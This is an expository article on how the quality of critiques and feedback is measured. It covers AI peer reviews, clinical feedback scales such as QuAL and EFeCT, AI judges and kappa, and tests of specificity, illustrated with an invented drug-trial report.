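# Measuring the specificity and depth of AI-generated critique

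## What a critique is and who relies on it

A critique is a written assessment that points out what is wrong with a piece of work, and sometimes explains why it is wrong and how to fix it. Teachers critique essays, senior doctors critique trainees' clinical reasoning, programmers critique one another's code, and scientists critique papers submitted to conferences. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write critiques too. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major research conference, provided one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

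Fluent critiques are easy to produce, but it is hard to tell whether they are any good. Education researchers have worked on this problem for decades, clinical educators have built scales to score critique quality, and AI researchers have added their own measures.

### Critique, grade and rewrite

The critic is the person or AI system that writes the critique. The author is the person or AI system that produced the work. The overseer is the person who has to accept, reject or correct the work. A schoolteacher marking an essay is both critic and overseer, while a journal editor who relies on other people's reviews is only an overseer.

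Some researchers use the word critique more narrowly. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines critique ability as the capacity to identify flaws in a model's answers, which leaves out explaining the flaws and suggesting fixes. A critique must at least say what is wrong, but much of the difference between good and bad critiques is in what the critic adds to that.

Researchers usually split a critique into critique points, each a single criticism, question or suggestion, before they score it. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) split 46,748 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, into about 321,000 weaknesses and 156,000 questions, or roughly ten points a review. The AI reviews they generated for the same papers had about 23 points each. Because a longer list isn't necessarily a better critique, most measures record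 the share of points that have a given quality.

A critique points out what is wrong with an answer, which makes it different from a verdict or a rewrite. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, defined the three as distinct tasks and trained OpenAI models on all of them together. In one of their examples, the model has to summarize the setting of a story, and its answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the answer contains a flaw, the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the rewrite is a new summary that places the kingdom in the game Minecraft. A reader who sees only the verdict has to find the problem, and one who sees only the rewrite has to compare two versions and guess which change mattered. That comparison is easy with a four-sentence summary but slow with a forty-page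 paper.

A grade can also be right for bad reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study reward models, which rate AI answers so that developers can train on the ratings. Some reward models output only a number. Others write a critique comparing two answers and then pick the better one. With only two options, a model can easily pick correctly even when its critique is unreliable, and developers who reward it for the pick alone also reinforce the bad critique. Li and colleagues therefore score the critique as well. They train one model, starting from human critiques, to list the key points that a sound critique should cover, and a second model to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the score is 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*). A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. An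 incorrect point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one, a choice that treats errors as more harmful to readers than omissions.

### Two readers

Authors read a critique to find out what to change. If it is vague, they have to guess, and if it is false, they may break something sound. Overseers need to know whether to trust the work, and a critique that misses the main flaw may wrongly reassure them. In AI-assisted oversight, people use AI critiques to help them judge work they cannot fully check alone. The hope is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify once someone has pointed it out.

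In the AAAI pilot, both authors and the committee members who decided on the papers read AI reviews alongside the human ones. The AI reviews carried no scores or recommendations, and authors could respond to them. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2, but also judged them more prone to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38 points. Both differences were larger among authors than among committee members. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. AI reviews could therefore satisfy authors while changing few decisions. However, these are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and a committee member whose judgment was already sound would have no reason to change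 it after reading a review that confirmed it.

### Two ideas from education

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, asked why students often fail to improve even when teachers give them regular and accurate judgments of their work. His answer draws on a definition from the management scholar Arkalgud Ramaprasad. Feedback is information about the gap between the actual level of something and a reference level, and it counts as feedback only when someone uses it to alter the gap. Sadler calls information that nobody can act on "dangling data". A grade without comments is often dangling data because the student cannot work out the teacher's reasons from it.

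Sadler argued that to close the gap, a student must have an idea of the standard, be able to compare the work with it, and then act to bring the two closer. All three conditions have to hold at once, so the same comment can be enough for one reader and useless to another. An experienced writer may need only the word "transition" in the margin, while a beginner needs to know what a good transition does and how to write one.

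Sadler's definition of feedback suits authors better than overseers. A comment that leads an overseer to reject a bad paper is useful even if nobody ever revises the paper, but Sadler's definition would not count it as feedback in that case. Sadler also gave a reason for caution about scoring critiques point by point. He held that the criteria for complex work interlock, and that breaking a judgment into parts tends to make it less valid. If a review raises one fatal objection and nine trivial ones, a plain average gives the fatal objection only a tenth of the weight.

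Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, built on the idea of the gap and divided feedback in two ways. Their first division is by the question that the feedback answers for the learner:

- Where am I going? (What is the goal?)
- How am I going? (What progress have I made towards it?)
- Where to next? (What should I do to get closer?)

Feedback can seem thorough but miss the goal of the assignment. One example is a teacher who comments on spelling and presentation when the assignment was to create a mood in a story.

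The other division is by level. Task feedback is about the product, for instance that an essay needs more on the Treaty of Versailles. Process feedback is about how the student did the work, such as the strategy used to organize a page. Self-regulation feedback prompts students to check their own work, and self-level feedback is about the person, typically praise such as "You are a great student". Hattie and Timperley argue that self-level feedback is the least effective because it contains so little information about the work. They rate process and self-regulation feedback as powerful for deeper learning, and task feedback as powerful when the student can use it to improve a strategy, which they think happens too rarely. They also cite a 1988 study by Ruth Butler in which comments alone led to learning gains, but marks, with or without comments, did not.

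AI researchers have applied these categories to peer review, with some loss. Yang and colleagues sort reviewers' questions into task, process and "feed-forward", which covers questions that point to a concrete revision. Task and process are two of the four levels, while feed-forward is one of the three questions, so a reviewer's question about process that also proposes a revision fits both headings but has to go under one.

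Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants to test how much feedback helps. Across all kinds of feedback, the average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, meaning that the average student with feedback did better than the average student without it by about half the usual spread between students. Rewards and punishments, which carry almost no information, averaged 0.24, and corrective feedback, typically right or wrong plus the correct answer, averaged 0.46. High-information feedback, which adds information about how the student worked, averaged 0.99. However, that average comes from 42 effects that varied widely, and the three groups come from different studies, so the tasks and students differed as well as the information. The studies also measured learning, whereas a critique can help an author fix a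 paper or an overseer decide correctly without either of them learning anything.

A larger obstacle to using these ideas on AI critiques is that frameworks for good feedback take accuracy for granted, since the source is usually a teacher. Yu (2025) drew this conclusion from a synthesis of 33 research reviews in *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*. AI systems sometimes misread a student's answer, apply criteria that do not exist or describe structures that are not in the work. Such feedback can answer all three of Hattie and Timperley's questions and still be wrong. Asking readers whether they found it useful does not help, since Hattie and Timperley warn against assuming that people who want feedback benefit from it.

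### AI judges and kappa

Scoring critiques by hand is slow, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that rates another system's output against stated criteria. They write the criteria into the prompt, sometimes with a few scored examples, and ask for a rating, a category or a choice between two outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used such judges and lists their known biases. A judge may be biased toward the first answer in a pair, the longer answer, output from a related model, or reasoning that is fluent but weak. The last bias is the most troubling when the goal is to catch critiques that only read well.

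Researchers therefore check an AI judge against people, usually with Cohen's kappa. Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction can reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues found that an AI judge matched human labels for 80% of weaknesses on whether the point was "expert-like" (high-level in content and backed by reasons), and for 78% of questions on whether the question tied several parts of the paper together. The kappas were 0.46 for the weaknesses and 0.58 for the questions. Expert-like weaknesses are uncommon, so raters who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. Working back from the formula, the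 expected chance agreement is about 63% for the weaknesses and 48% for the questions.

Experts also disagree with each other, so it is unfair to expect a kappa of 1 between an AI judge and experts. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on AI-written literature surveys, the average kappa between an AI judge and human experts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves and about zero for a random rater. As *PsychoSafe* (2026) notes, plain kappa also penalizes a near miss on a scale from 1 to 5 as heavily as a large error, so raters who never differ by more than a point can still have a low kappa.

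### Five critiques of one report

A short invented report of a drug trial shows how the qualities of a critique come apart.

> We randomly assigned 200 patients, 100 to a drug and 100 to placebo. Forty of those on the drug dropped out. Of the 60 who finished, 45 improved (75%), compared with 60 of the 100 on placebo (60%). We conclude that the drug works.

Five critics respond:

- A: "A clear, well-organized report. More detail on methods would strengthen it."
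- B: "The sample is small. Run a larger trial."
- C: "In the third sentence, 45 of 60 is 70%, not 75%. Correct it."
- D: "The third sentence counts only the 60 who finished."
- E: "The third sentence leaves out the 40 who dropped out. If none of them improved, the drug's rate is 45%, below placebo. Report all 100 and say why the 40 left."

These figures can't establish that the drug works, though it may, because the authors counted everyone on placebo but only the patients who finished on the drug. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference can be credited to the drug. Leaving out the dropouts can make the groups different again. Patients may have quit because the drug did nothing for them or made them ill, in which case the 60 who stayed are the ones it suited. Of the 100 who started on the drug, 45 are known to have improved, so the rate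 is between 45%, if none of the 40 dropouts improved, and 85%, if all of them did. Just to match placebo, 15 of the 40 would have to have improved, and the report doesn't include how many did.

E is the best of the five critiques by almost any measure. The order of the other four depends on the criterion. C ranks very high for how exactly it refers to the text, because it points to a sentence, cites two figures and offers a correction. But the correction is wrong, since 45 of 60 is 75%, and an author who followed it would add an error to the report. C therefore ranks last for truth, below even A, whose request for more detail would be fair comment on almost any report this short.

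B and D are harder to compare. B is a reasonable worry, since chance alone would produce a gap this wide between groups of 60 and 100 about one time in twenty, and it gives the author something to do. But a larger trial that again counted only the finishers on the drug would have the same flaw and cost more. D is true and points to the right sentence, but it doesn't explain why the count matters or what to do about it. D alone would be enough for a statistician overseeing the trial to withhold approval. An author who saw nothing wrong with counting only the finishers, however, could read it as a description of the method and change nothing.

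## Scales for scoring feedback in clinical training

Canadian specialty programs divide the work of doctors in training into tasks called entrustable professional activities, such as resuscitating a critically ill patient. A supervising doctor watches the trainee perform one, rates them from 1 ("I had to do") to 5 ("I didn't need to be there") and writes a short comment. A competence committee later reads the collected forms and decides whether the trainee can progress. The supervisor is the critic, the trainee is the author of the work and the committee is the overseer. The committee can't check the work itself, as an editor could by rereading a manuscript.

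### Why schools score their supervisors' comments

Committees learn little from the ratings because most of them are high. In *Validity evidence for the Quality of Assessment for Learning score*, Woods, Singh and colleagues (2022) sampled 52 forms from two emergency medicine programs, and 86.5% had a rating of 4 or 5. Committees therefore rely on the comments, which vary widely. Woods and colleagues reproduce two comments that each accompanied a rating of 4. One is, in full, "Trainee managed patient well". The other, at more than 200 words, describes a man who was bleeding heavily a week after surgery, lists what the trainee did for him, and suggests that the trainee open the next call for help with a short summary of the emergency.

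Supervisors may write short comments because they are unwilling to criticize trainees they hardly know, a problem that *The influence of clinical coaching teams on quality of entrustable professional activity* (Singh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) calls the "failure to fail". They may say more aloud, but the committee gets only the written record. *Quality of Narratives in Assessment* (Chakroun, Dion and colleagues, 2023) notes that a comment can also sound positive while carrying a coded warning that the trainee has to decipher. Woods and colleagues argue that if most comments in a program are poor, the committee's decisions come into question as well.

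### The QuAL score

Chan, Sebok-Syer and colleagues (2020), in *The Quality of Assessment of Learning (Qual) Score*, designed a scale for short comments that accompany a workplace rating. It is now usually called the Quality of Assessment for Learning (QuAL) score. A rater reads the comment and answers three questions:

- **Evidence.** Does the supervisor give enough evidence about the trainee's performance? (0 for no comment at all, 1 for a comment without enough evidence, 2 for some evidence, 3 for a full description)
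- **Suggestion.** Does the supervisor suggest an improvement? (0 or 1)
- **Link.** Does the suggestion relate to the behavior that the supervisor described? (0 or 1)

The total runs from 0 to 5. "Trainee managed patient well" would score 1, and the comment about the bleeding patient would score 5. Since evidence accounts for three of the five points, a full description with no advice scores 3. A score of 3 was enough to count as high quality in *but Why?*, a study of 838 assessments of trainee eye surgeons.

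To validate the score, Woods and colleagues tested whether comments that score well also seem useful to the people who use them. They recruited eight trainees, eight advisors who coach trainees, and eight committee members from four programs. Each rater first judged 26 comments for usefulness and then scored 13 of them with QuAL. The correlation between the two ratings was highest for trainees (0.80), followed by advisors (0.75) and committee members (0.68), where 1 would be a perfect match. In one of the four groups of raters, the committee members' correlation was only 0.26 and not statistically significant. Woods and colleagues suggest that QuAL may suit coaching better than decisions, or that a single comment matters less to someone looking for trends across many.

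Raters agree well with one another. Woods and colleagues found a reliability of 0.72 to 0.94 between any two raters, depending on the group, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from differences between the comments. In *The Quality of Assessment for Learning score for evaluating written feedback* (2023), Choo, Woods and colleagues repeated the test by having two committee members and two medical students score 50 anesthesiology comments without being taught how to apply the scale. Reliability was 0.90 for both pairs. Medical students can match faculty because scoring a comment takes little knowledge of anesthesiology, which also means that high agreement is no evidence that the comments are medically correct.

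Language models can also apply QuAL, though the evidence item is harder for them. In *Instant Feedback on Feedback*, Kwan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to score comments drawn from a set of 2,766 in radiology. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong labels. Before further training, both models exceeded 0.88 on suggestion and link, but on evidence GPT-4o reached 0.52 and GPT-4.1 only 0.32. After further training on scored comments, both exceeded 0.82. Most remaining errors were between neighboring middle levels of evidence, which human raters also struggle to tell apart.

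### The EFeCT tool

Ross, Hamza and colleagues (2022), in *Development of and Preliminary Validity Evidence for the EFeCT Feedback Scoring Tool*, objected that QuAL requires a suggestion for improvement. A supervisor who explains exactly what a trainee did well, so that the trainee can do it again, cannot earn full marks. They also wanted a scale that office staff could use, since doctors have little time to score comments. From 89 articles on good feedback, a panel of six drew up the Evaluation of Feedback Captured Tool (EFeCT). A comment earns one point for each of five things it contains:

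- what the learner did
- some context, such as the type of patient, to help the learner recall the encounter
- how well the learner did
- which specific skill went well or needs work
- how the learner did it well, or how to do it better

Each point is scored independently, so a comment can earn the last point without earning the second. A comment that teaches without referring to the learner's performance scores 0. "Took a good history from a patient with diabetes" earns at least three points, for the task, the context and the verdict, but it doesn't identify anything for the learner to change.

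In each of five sessions, Ross and colleagues had three to six raters practice on five comments and then score 100 more independently. The raters included clinical teachers, support staff and students from outside the health professions. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical scores that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.89 and 0.94.

A later study found agreement harder to maintain. Lee, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of Narrative Feedback in Entrustable Professional Activities*, had three raters apply EFeCT to comments on third-year medical students. The intraclass correlation was 0.67 on a first batch of 22 comments. The raters then met to resolve their disagreements and reached 0.96 on a second batch of 24, but the correlation over the full sample of 748 was 0.66. The raters may have started to score differently again,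 but part of the fall could come from how the correlation is calculated. It compares the raters' disagreements with the spread of scores among the comments, and most of these comments scored 4 or 5, so even small disagreements would lower it considerably.

### What real comments score

The largest set of human scores comes from Iftikhar's *Assessing the Quality of Narrative Feedback in Undergraduate Medical Education*. Eleven trained raters applied QuAL to 7,470 evaluations of medical students. The median score was 2 out of 5, and 17% scored 5. More than half of the comments contained no direct evidence of what the student had done. Although 70.2% included a suggestion, only 36.9% of those suggestions referred to a specific observed performance, so about a quarter of all comments included a suggestion of this kind.

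Feedback scores depend a good deal on who writes the comment. Singh and colleagues scored 174 emergency medicine assessments and found that differences between supervisors accounted for 26% of the variation in scores. The same supervisors' assessments averaged 3.6 when they were coaching the trainee over two or three months and 3.5 when they were not, a difference that was not significant.

Lee and colleagues used EFeCT to score feedback and found much better comments, with a mean of 4.3 and 59% scoring the full 5. The form probably helped, because supervisors could not submit it until they had described the case, said what the student did well and why, and named something to improve. Those three boxes cover most of what EFeCT scores. Even so, 36.5% of the comments lost the last point because they did not explain how the student had done something well or could do it better. Only 2.9% lost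 the point for context.

Chakroun and colleagues piloted a broader checklist at a Canadian university. They took seven quality indicators from a review of 47 articles and applied six of them to 550 comments from three parts of the medical program. (The seventh, whether the comment justifies the mark, did not apply because they had no marks.) Two members of the team checked every comment:

| Indicator | Share of comments, across batches and raters |
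|---|---|
| Recommends how to improve | 4–13% |
| Balances strengths and weaknesses | 3–15% |
| Compares performance with an expected standard | 0–32% |
| Describes specific attitudes, knowledge or skills | 79–100% |
| Uses clear language | 97–100% |
| Avoids a judgmental style | 97–100% |

Only six of the 550 comments met all six indicators. Supervisors nearly always wrote clearly and politely but rarely told students what to do next. Chakroun and colleagues suggest that some supervisors feared damaging their relationship with the student, others lacked coaching skills, and some may have given their advice in conversation.

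The two raters agreed on at least 88.7% of comments for every indicator, but this overstates the checklist's reliability. In the first batch of 150 comments, one rater found that none made a comparison with an expected standard, and the other found that 10.7% of them did. They therefore agreed on 89.3% of the batch. Because one rater always answered no, the agreement expected by chance is also 89.3%, so kappa is 0.

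About 70% of the comments in Iftikhar's study included suggestions for improvement, compared with at most 13% in Chakroun and colleagues' study. The schools, forms and definitions all differed, so there is no single human standard for judging AI feedback. An AI system that always makes a suggestion would look far more impressive compared with the supervisors in Chakroun and colleagues' study than with those in Iftikhar's.

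### Scoring critiques A to E

QuAL needs two changes in wording before it can be used to score the five critiques of the drug-trial report. "The trainee's performance" becomes the report, and "the behavior described" becomes the part of the report the critic describes. Raters of clinical comments have not seen the trainee at work, so the critiques scored below were not checked against the report either. Another rater might give an evidence score one point higher or lower.

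| Critique | Evidence (0–3) | Suggestion (0–1) | Link (0–1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear report, add detail on methods | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B: small sample, run a larger trial | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C: 45 of 60 is 70%, correct it (false) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D: counts only the 60 who finished | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E: leaves out the 40 dropouts, report all 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

C and E both receive full marks, although C's claim is false. D identifies the flaw that invalidates the trial, yet it scores no higher than A, a stock request for more detail.

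A rater who did the division would notice that C is wrong, but could only mark it down on evidence, because QuAL has no item for accuracy. Most clinical claims are harder to check. A committee can't tell from a comment, for example, whether the trainee really forgot to ask about allergies. EFeCT would not separate C from E either, since C also covers what the author did, where, how well, which figure needs work and how to fix it. Other scales also omit accuracy. *An innovative assessment tool for evaluating narrative feedback quality* (Jacobs, van Son and colleagues, 2023) presents a 20-point rubric for feedback that students write about their courses. The rubric awards up to 2 points for spelling and grammar but none for accuracy.

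These scales rest on the same assumption Yu points out in feedback frameworks, that the feedback is accurate. This is reasonable for an experienced doctor who has just watched a trainee and whose usual failing is writing too little, but not for an AI system.

### GPT-4o against neurology faculty

Fruitman, Severin and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, used both scales to compare GPT-4o with human experts. Four medical students, two from Harvard and two from Adelaide, each worked through five simulated neurology cases on an online platform, producing 20 transcripts. All four were co-investigators on the study. In each case, the student typed questions to obtain the patient's history, examination findings and test results, then entered an assessment (what is wrong) and a plan (what to do about it).

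GPT-4o and the experts wrote feedback on each transcript in two parts. For history and examination, two neurologists and a medical educator wrote 60 comments in total. For assessment and plan, a neurologist and a hematologist wrote 40. GPT-4o wrote 20 comments for each part. The experts and GPT-4o all received a list of each case's key points, which faculty had agreed on in advance. They were not told how raters would score their feedback. Two neurology educators then scored each part without being told who had written what.

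| | History and examination: GPT-4o | History and examination: experts | Assessment and plan: GPT-4o | Assessment and plan: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median QuAL score | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median EFeCT score | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Comments that discussed key points | 20 of 20 | 39 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 39 of 40 |
| Median length in words | 47 | 43 | 49.5 | 74.5 |

GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant on both scales for history and examination, but on neither scale for assessment and plan. Fruitman and colleagues suggest that feedback on history-taking resembles working through a checklist, which suits a language model, while a diagnosis and plan can be right in more than one way. A medical education consultant separately checked GPT-4o's feedback for accuracy and found no medical errors, but did not check the experts' feedback.

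GPT-4o's lead on history and examination is smaller than it may sound. For each transcript, the researchers averaged the three experts' scores and compared that average with GPT-4o's single score, so the average fell below 5 if even one expert lost a point. The experts lost points for evidence on QuAL and mostly for context on EFeCT, where context is the cue that helps a learner remember the patient. A busy doctor on a ward may need that cue, but a student who has just finished a simulated case probably doesn't.

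The list of key points also made GPT-4o's task much easier. For the headache case, it included the findings a good history would reveal (the worst headache of the patient's life, fever and a stiff neck), the correct diagnosis of bacterial meningitis, and the treatment, antibiotics and dexamethasone. GPT-4o only had to compare the transcript with this list and report the gaps, without diagnosing meningitis or deciding which findings mattered. The researchers also gave it a summary of how often the student had asked open and closed questions or requested examinations and tests, while the experts had to work this out from the transcript.

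The experts had the same key points, so the list alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it limits what the result can show about critique in general, because someone reviewing a research paper or a large program has no agreed list of what should be there, and deciding what matters is a large part of the job. Fruitman and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have skipped some key points on purpose, to concentrate on what a particular student most needed to hear. Those omissions would still be scored as gaps in coverage.

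### The ceiling

Both raters gave all 20 of GPT-4o's comments on history and examination 5 out of 5 on both scales. Because every score is at the maximum (a ceiling effect), the scores can't be used to tell whether some comments were better than others. The scales left no room for a stronger model to score higher, and a somewhat weaker one might have scored the same.

The ceiling also makes the result for assessment and plan hard to interpret. GPT-4o and the experts both had a median QuAL score of 5.0, which could mean that their feedback was equally good or that it differed in ways QuAL does not measure. With a sample of 20 transcripts, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

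QuAL and EFeCT work well when many comments have little content. In Iftikhar's sample, where the median score was 2, each extra point marks something a student would notice, such as the first concrete observation or the first piece of advice. A language model given a transcript, a list of key points and a request for feedback will nearly always supply an observation, a suggestion and a link between them. Its comments still differ in whether the observation is correct, whether it concerns the most important problem and whether the advice would work, but neither scale has an item for any of these. *Feasibility of Privacy-preserving Locally Hosted Language Models*, a study of AI feedback on medical students' reflective essays, found that none of the available tools was designed for feedback written by a language model, and created its own rubric.

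### Other trials of AI feedback

AI feedback does not always reach the top of the scale. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026) randomized 13 instructors at a Yale workshop where first-year students practiced interviewing actors who played patients. One group wrote feedback as usual. The other group used software to transcribe each session, had GPT-4o summarize their spoken feedback, and edited the summary. The median EFeCT score was 2 for the usual feedback and 3 for the AI-assisted feedback. By comparison, the two teaching sites that Ross and colleagues followed improved by about 0.3 points over two to three years.

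GPT-4o was instructed to summarize what instructors had said and add nothing, so the critique still came from the instructors. The gain shows that instructors say more than they write down. The median comment length also rose from 46 words to 313, and a longer comment has more chances to include each of the five elements.

GPT-4o's summaries scored a median of 3 here, while its feedback in the neurology study scored 4.5 and 5 on the same scale. The tasks differed, and so did the raters' standards. Talwalkar and colleagues' raters awarded the first point only if the comment explicitly stated that the student had interviewed a patient or completed a history. Raw EFeCT scores are therefore of little use outside the study that produced them.

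In the Yale trial, Talwalkar and colleagues also checked accuracy, which EFeCT does not score, by comparing 117 statements from eight unedited summaries with the transcripts. Eight statements (6.8%) misrepresented what had happened, and two described events that never took place. Instructors removed seven of the eight misrepresentations when they edited the summaries, but neither of the invented events. Across the whole trial, the edited feedback scored no higher than the unedited summaries.

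Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students' Clinical Clerkship Logs*, used a rubric from research on essay feedback that includes an item for accuracy. Ten doctors and ten medical students compared feedback from GPT-4o and from supervisors on 161 weekly logs that students in Japan had written about their hospital work. GPT-4o had only the log, while the supervisors had worked with the student. The AI feedback was nearly four times as long. It did far better on referring to criteria and giving clear directions, where its odds of a higher rating were about 12 and 7 times those of the supervisors' feedback. On accuracy, its odds were 1.35 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. On prioritization, or whether feedback concentrates on what matters most, they were 1.7 times as high, but this difference was not significant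 after correction for the number of comparisons.

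## When a critique is specific

Advice on feedback nearly always includes being specific, but people use the word for three different properties of a critique point. Grounding is how clearly the point refers to an identifiable part of the work. Specificity in the strict sense is how much the point depends on the particular work. A highly specific point is true of that work but would be false or out of place in a critique of most others. Detail is how much the critic spells out, such as figures, examples or the names of missing experiments. The five critiques of the drug trial show that a point can have one of these properties without the others.

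| Critique | Refers to an identifiable part | True of this report but not of most others | Detail | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear report, add detail on methods | Barely | No | Little | 11 |
| B: small sample, run a larger trial | Yes, the sample size | No | Little | 8 |
| C: 45 of 60 is 70%, correct it (false) | Yes, the third sentence | No, because it is false | Some | 13 |
| D: counts only the 60 who finished | Yes, the third sentence | Yes | Little | 9 |
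| E: leaves out the 40 dropouts, report all 100 | Yes, the third sentence | Yes | Much | 31 |

B refers to something the author can find, but its two sentences would fit almost any trial of this size. C is exact but false. D gives hardly any detail, but it describes a flaw that most trials don't have.

Length is a poor guide to specificity. A is longer than D but much less specific. A could be made as long as E by listing the methods the author might describe, such as recruitment, dosing, blinding, outcome measures and statistical analysis. That would add detail, but the list would apply to nearly any short report of a trial.

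### The swap test

To test whether a comment is specific in the strict sense, we can imagine attaching it to another work of the same kind and ask whether anyone would notice. Researchers who received A about a different drug trial would have no reason to suspect a mix-up, and B would go unnoticed in most trials with a couple of hundred patients. D would puzzle researchers whose trial had no dropouts.

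One can test whether a comment is specific by moving it to another work, but the result depends on which work one picks. Hattie and Timperley's example of task feedback, that an essay needs more on the Treaty of Versailles, would look absurd on a chemistry report but might fit half the essays in the same history class. Swapping the comment between similar works is a harder and more useful test.

Incidental details can also reveal a swap. If B had been worded "your trial of 200 patients is too small", someone who ran a trial with 300 patients would spot the mistake, though the criticism is just as generic as before. It is better to adjust the names and numbers to fit the second work and then ask whether the criticism still holds. B would hold for most small trials, and D would fail wherever the authors had counted everyone. C needs a different check because its claim is false even for the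 report it was written about.

### Specific behavior and general impressions

Simard, Côté and colleagues (2021), in *CanMEDS Competencies in Family Medicine Residents*, studied written comments on trainee family doctors at Université Laval in Quebec. They counted a comment as specific if it referred to facts or behavior rather than to general or interpretive matters. "Great clerk orientation and supervision" qualified, because supervising a student is something the trainee did, but "Adequate knowledge for the training level" did not. They scored relevance and suggestions for improvement separately. Across 400 reports, specificity correlated only 0.41 with relevance and 0.30 with suggestions, so specific comments often lacked either relevance or a suggestion for improvement.

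Pelgrim, Kramer and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of written narrative feedback and reflection*, sorted comments on trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands into three levels of specificity. A specific comment made clear which part of the consultation it concerned and what went well or badly, or why. A moderately specific comment, such as "physical examination", supplied only one of these. A comment such as "pleasant contact" was rated not specific. One researcher rated sample forms alongside each of two colleagues, and agreement between the raters gave kappas of 0.67 and 0.77. Of trainers' comments on what the trainee could do better, 74% were specific, although some trainers wrote far more specific comments than others.

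These definitions set a lower bar than the swap test. Pelgrim and colleagues give as an example of a fully specific comment that the consultation "could have been finished more quickly", which is true of many consultations. A trainee can still use the comment because the form records one encounter and the trainee was there. Pelgrim and colleagues worried mainly that trainees who reread a vague comment months later would not remember what had prompted it. Someone who receives a vague comment on a forty-page paper may not be able to work out what it refers to even on the day it arrives.

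### Generic comments in AI reviews

*MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to comment on scientific papers. When users rated how specific the comments were, they rated 29% of the system's comments as generic, compared with about 60% for simpler ways of prompting the same model. They also rated 3.7 of its comments per paper as good, compared with 1.7 for the best of the simpler methods.

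MARG divides a paper among several copies of GPT-4, which exchange messages with a copy that leads the group. Other copies act as experts with narrower jobs. One designs the experiments needed to test the paper's claims, so that the group can compare them with the experiments the authors ran. In early tests, D'Arcy and colleagues found that without this step the model gave generic comments and had difficulty identifying missing experiments. A final stage revises each comment to make it clear, specific and valid, or deletes it.

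D'Arcy and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare AI comments with similar ones from human reviewers and label each AI comment as less, equally or more specific. With this method, a comment can be labeled more specific when it is only more detailed. In one pair, the human reviewer complained that the paper described its experiments in too little detail for others to reproduce them. The AI comment was a request for the datasets, the training and evaluation processes, the code and the parameters, and GPT-4 labeled it more specific. It is more detailed, but the same list would fit most machine-learning papers that leave out some of their methods.

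### The RevUtil scale

Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, created a dataset called RevUtil for measuring how useful review comments are to authors. It contains 1,430 human-labeled comments from reviews at machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Three raters scored each comment from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including one that combines grounding and specificity:

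| Score | Definition | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not grounded | The analysis is poor. |
| 2 | Weakly grounded and not specific | On many datasets, the improvement over other approaches is marginal. |
| 3 | Weakly grounded and specific | Some captions should define all the variables in the figure. |
| 4 | Fully grounded but under-specific | In one numbered figure, a particular model seems out of place. |
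| 5 | Fully grounded and specific | The differences in one numbered table are too small to show which methods work. |

Grounding counts more than specificity on this scale. A comment gets a 4 if it identifies the relevant part of the paper but leaves the problem unclear, and a 3 if it explains the problem but leaves the author to find the part. Sadallah and colleagues reason that authors first need to know where to look. A comment can be fully grounded without a page or figure number if it discusses something unique to the paper.

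"Specific" here means that the reviewer makes clear what is wrong or missing, which is closer to detail than to specificity in the strict sense. The example at level 5 would fit many papers whose methods performed about equally well. The raters scored comments without having the papers, so they couldn't catch false ones. C and E would probably both get a 5. D might get a 4 because it identifies the sentence but doesn't explain what is wrong with counting only the finishers.

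B is harder to score, and the raters disagreed most often about comments like it. Some thought authors could find the relevant part of their paper from an implicit reference, such as a complaint that they tested their method on only two datasets, while others did not. The average weighted kappa between raters, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.435, the lowest of the four qualities in the dataset. However, at least two of the three raters gave the same score to 1,243 of the comments, more than for any other quality, so a high rate of chance agreement may partly explain the low kappa.

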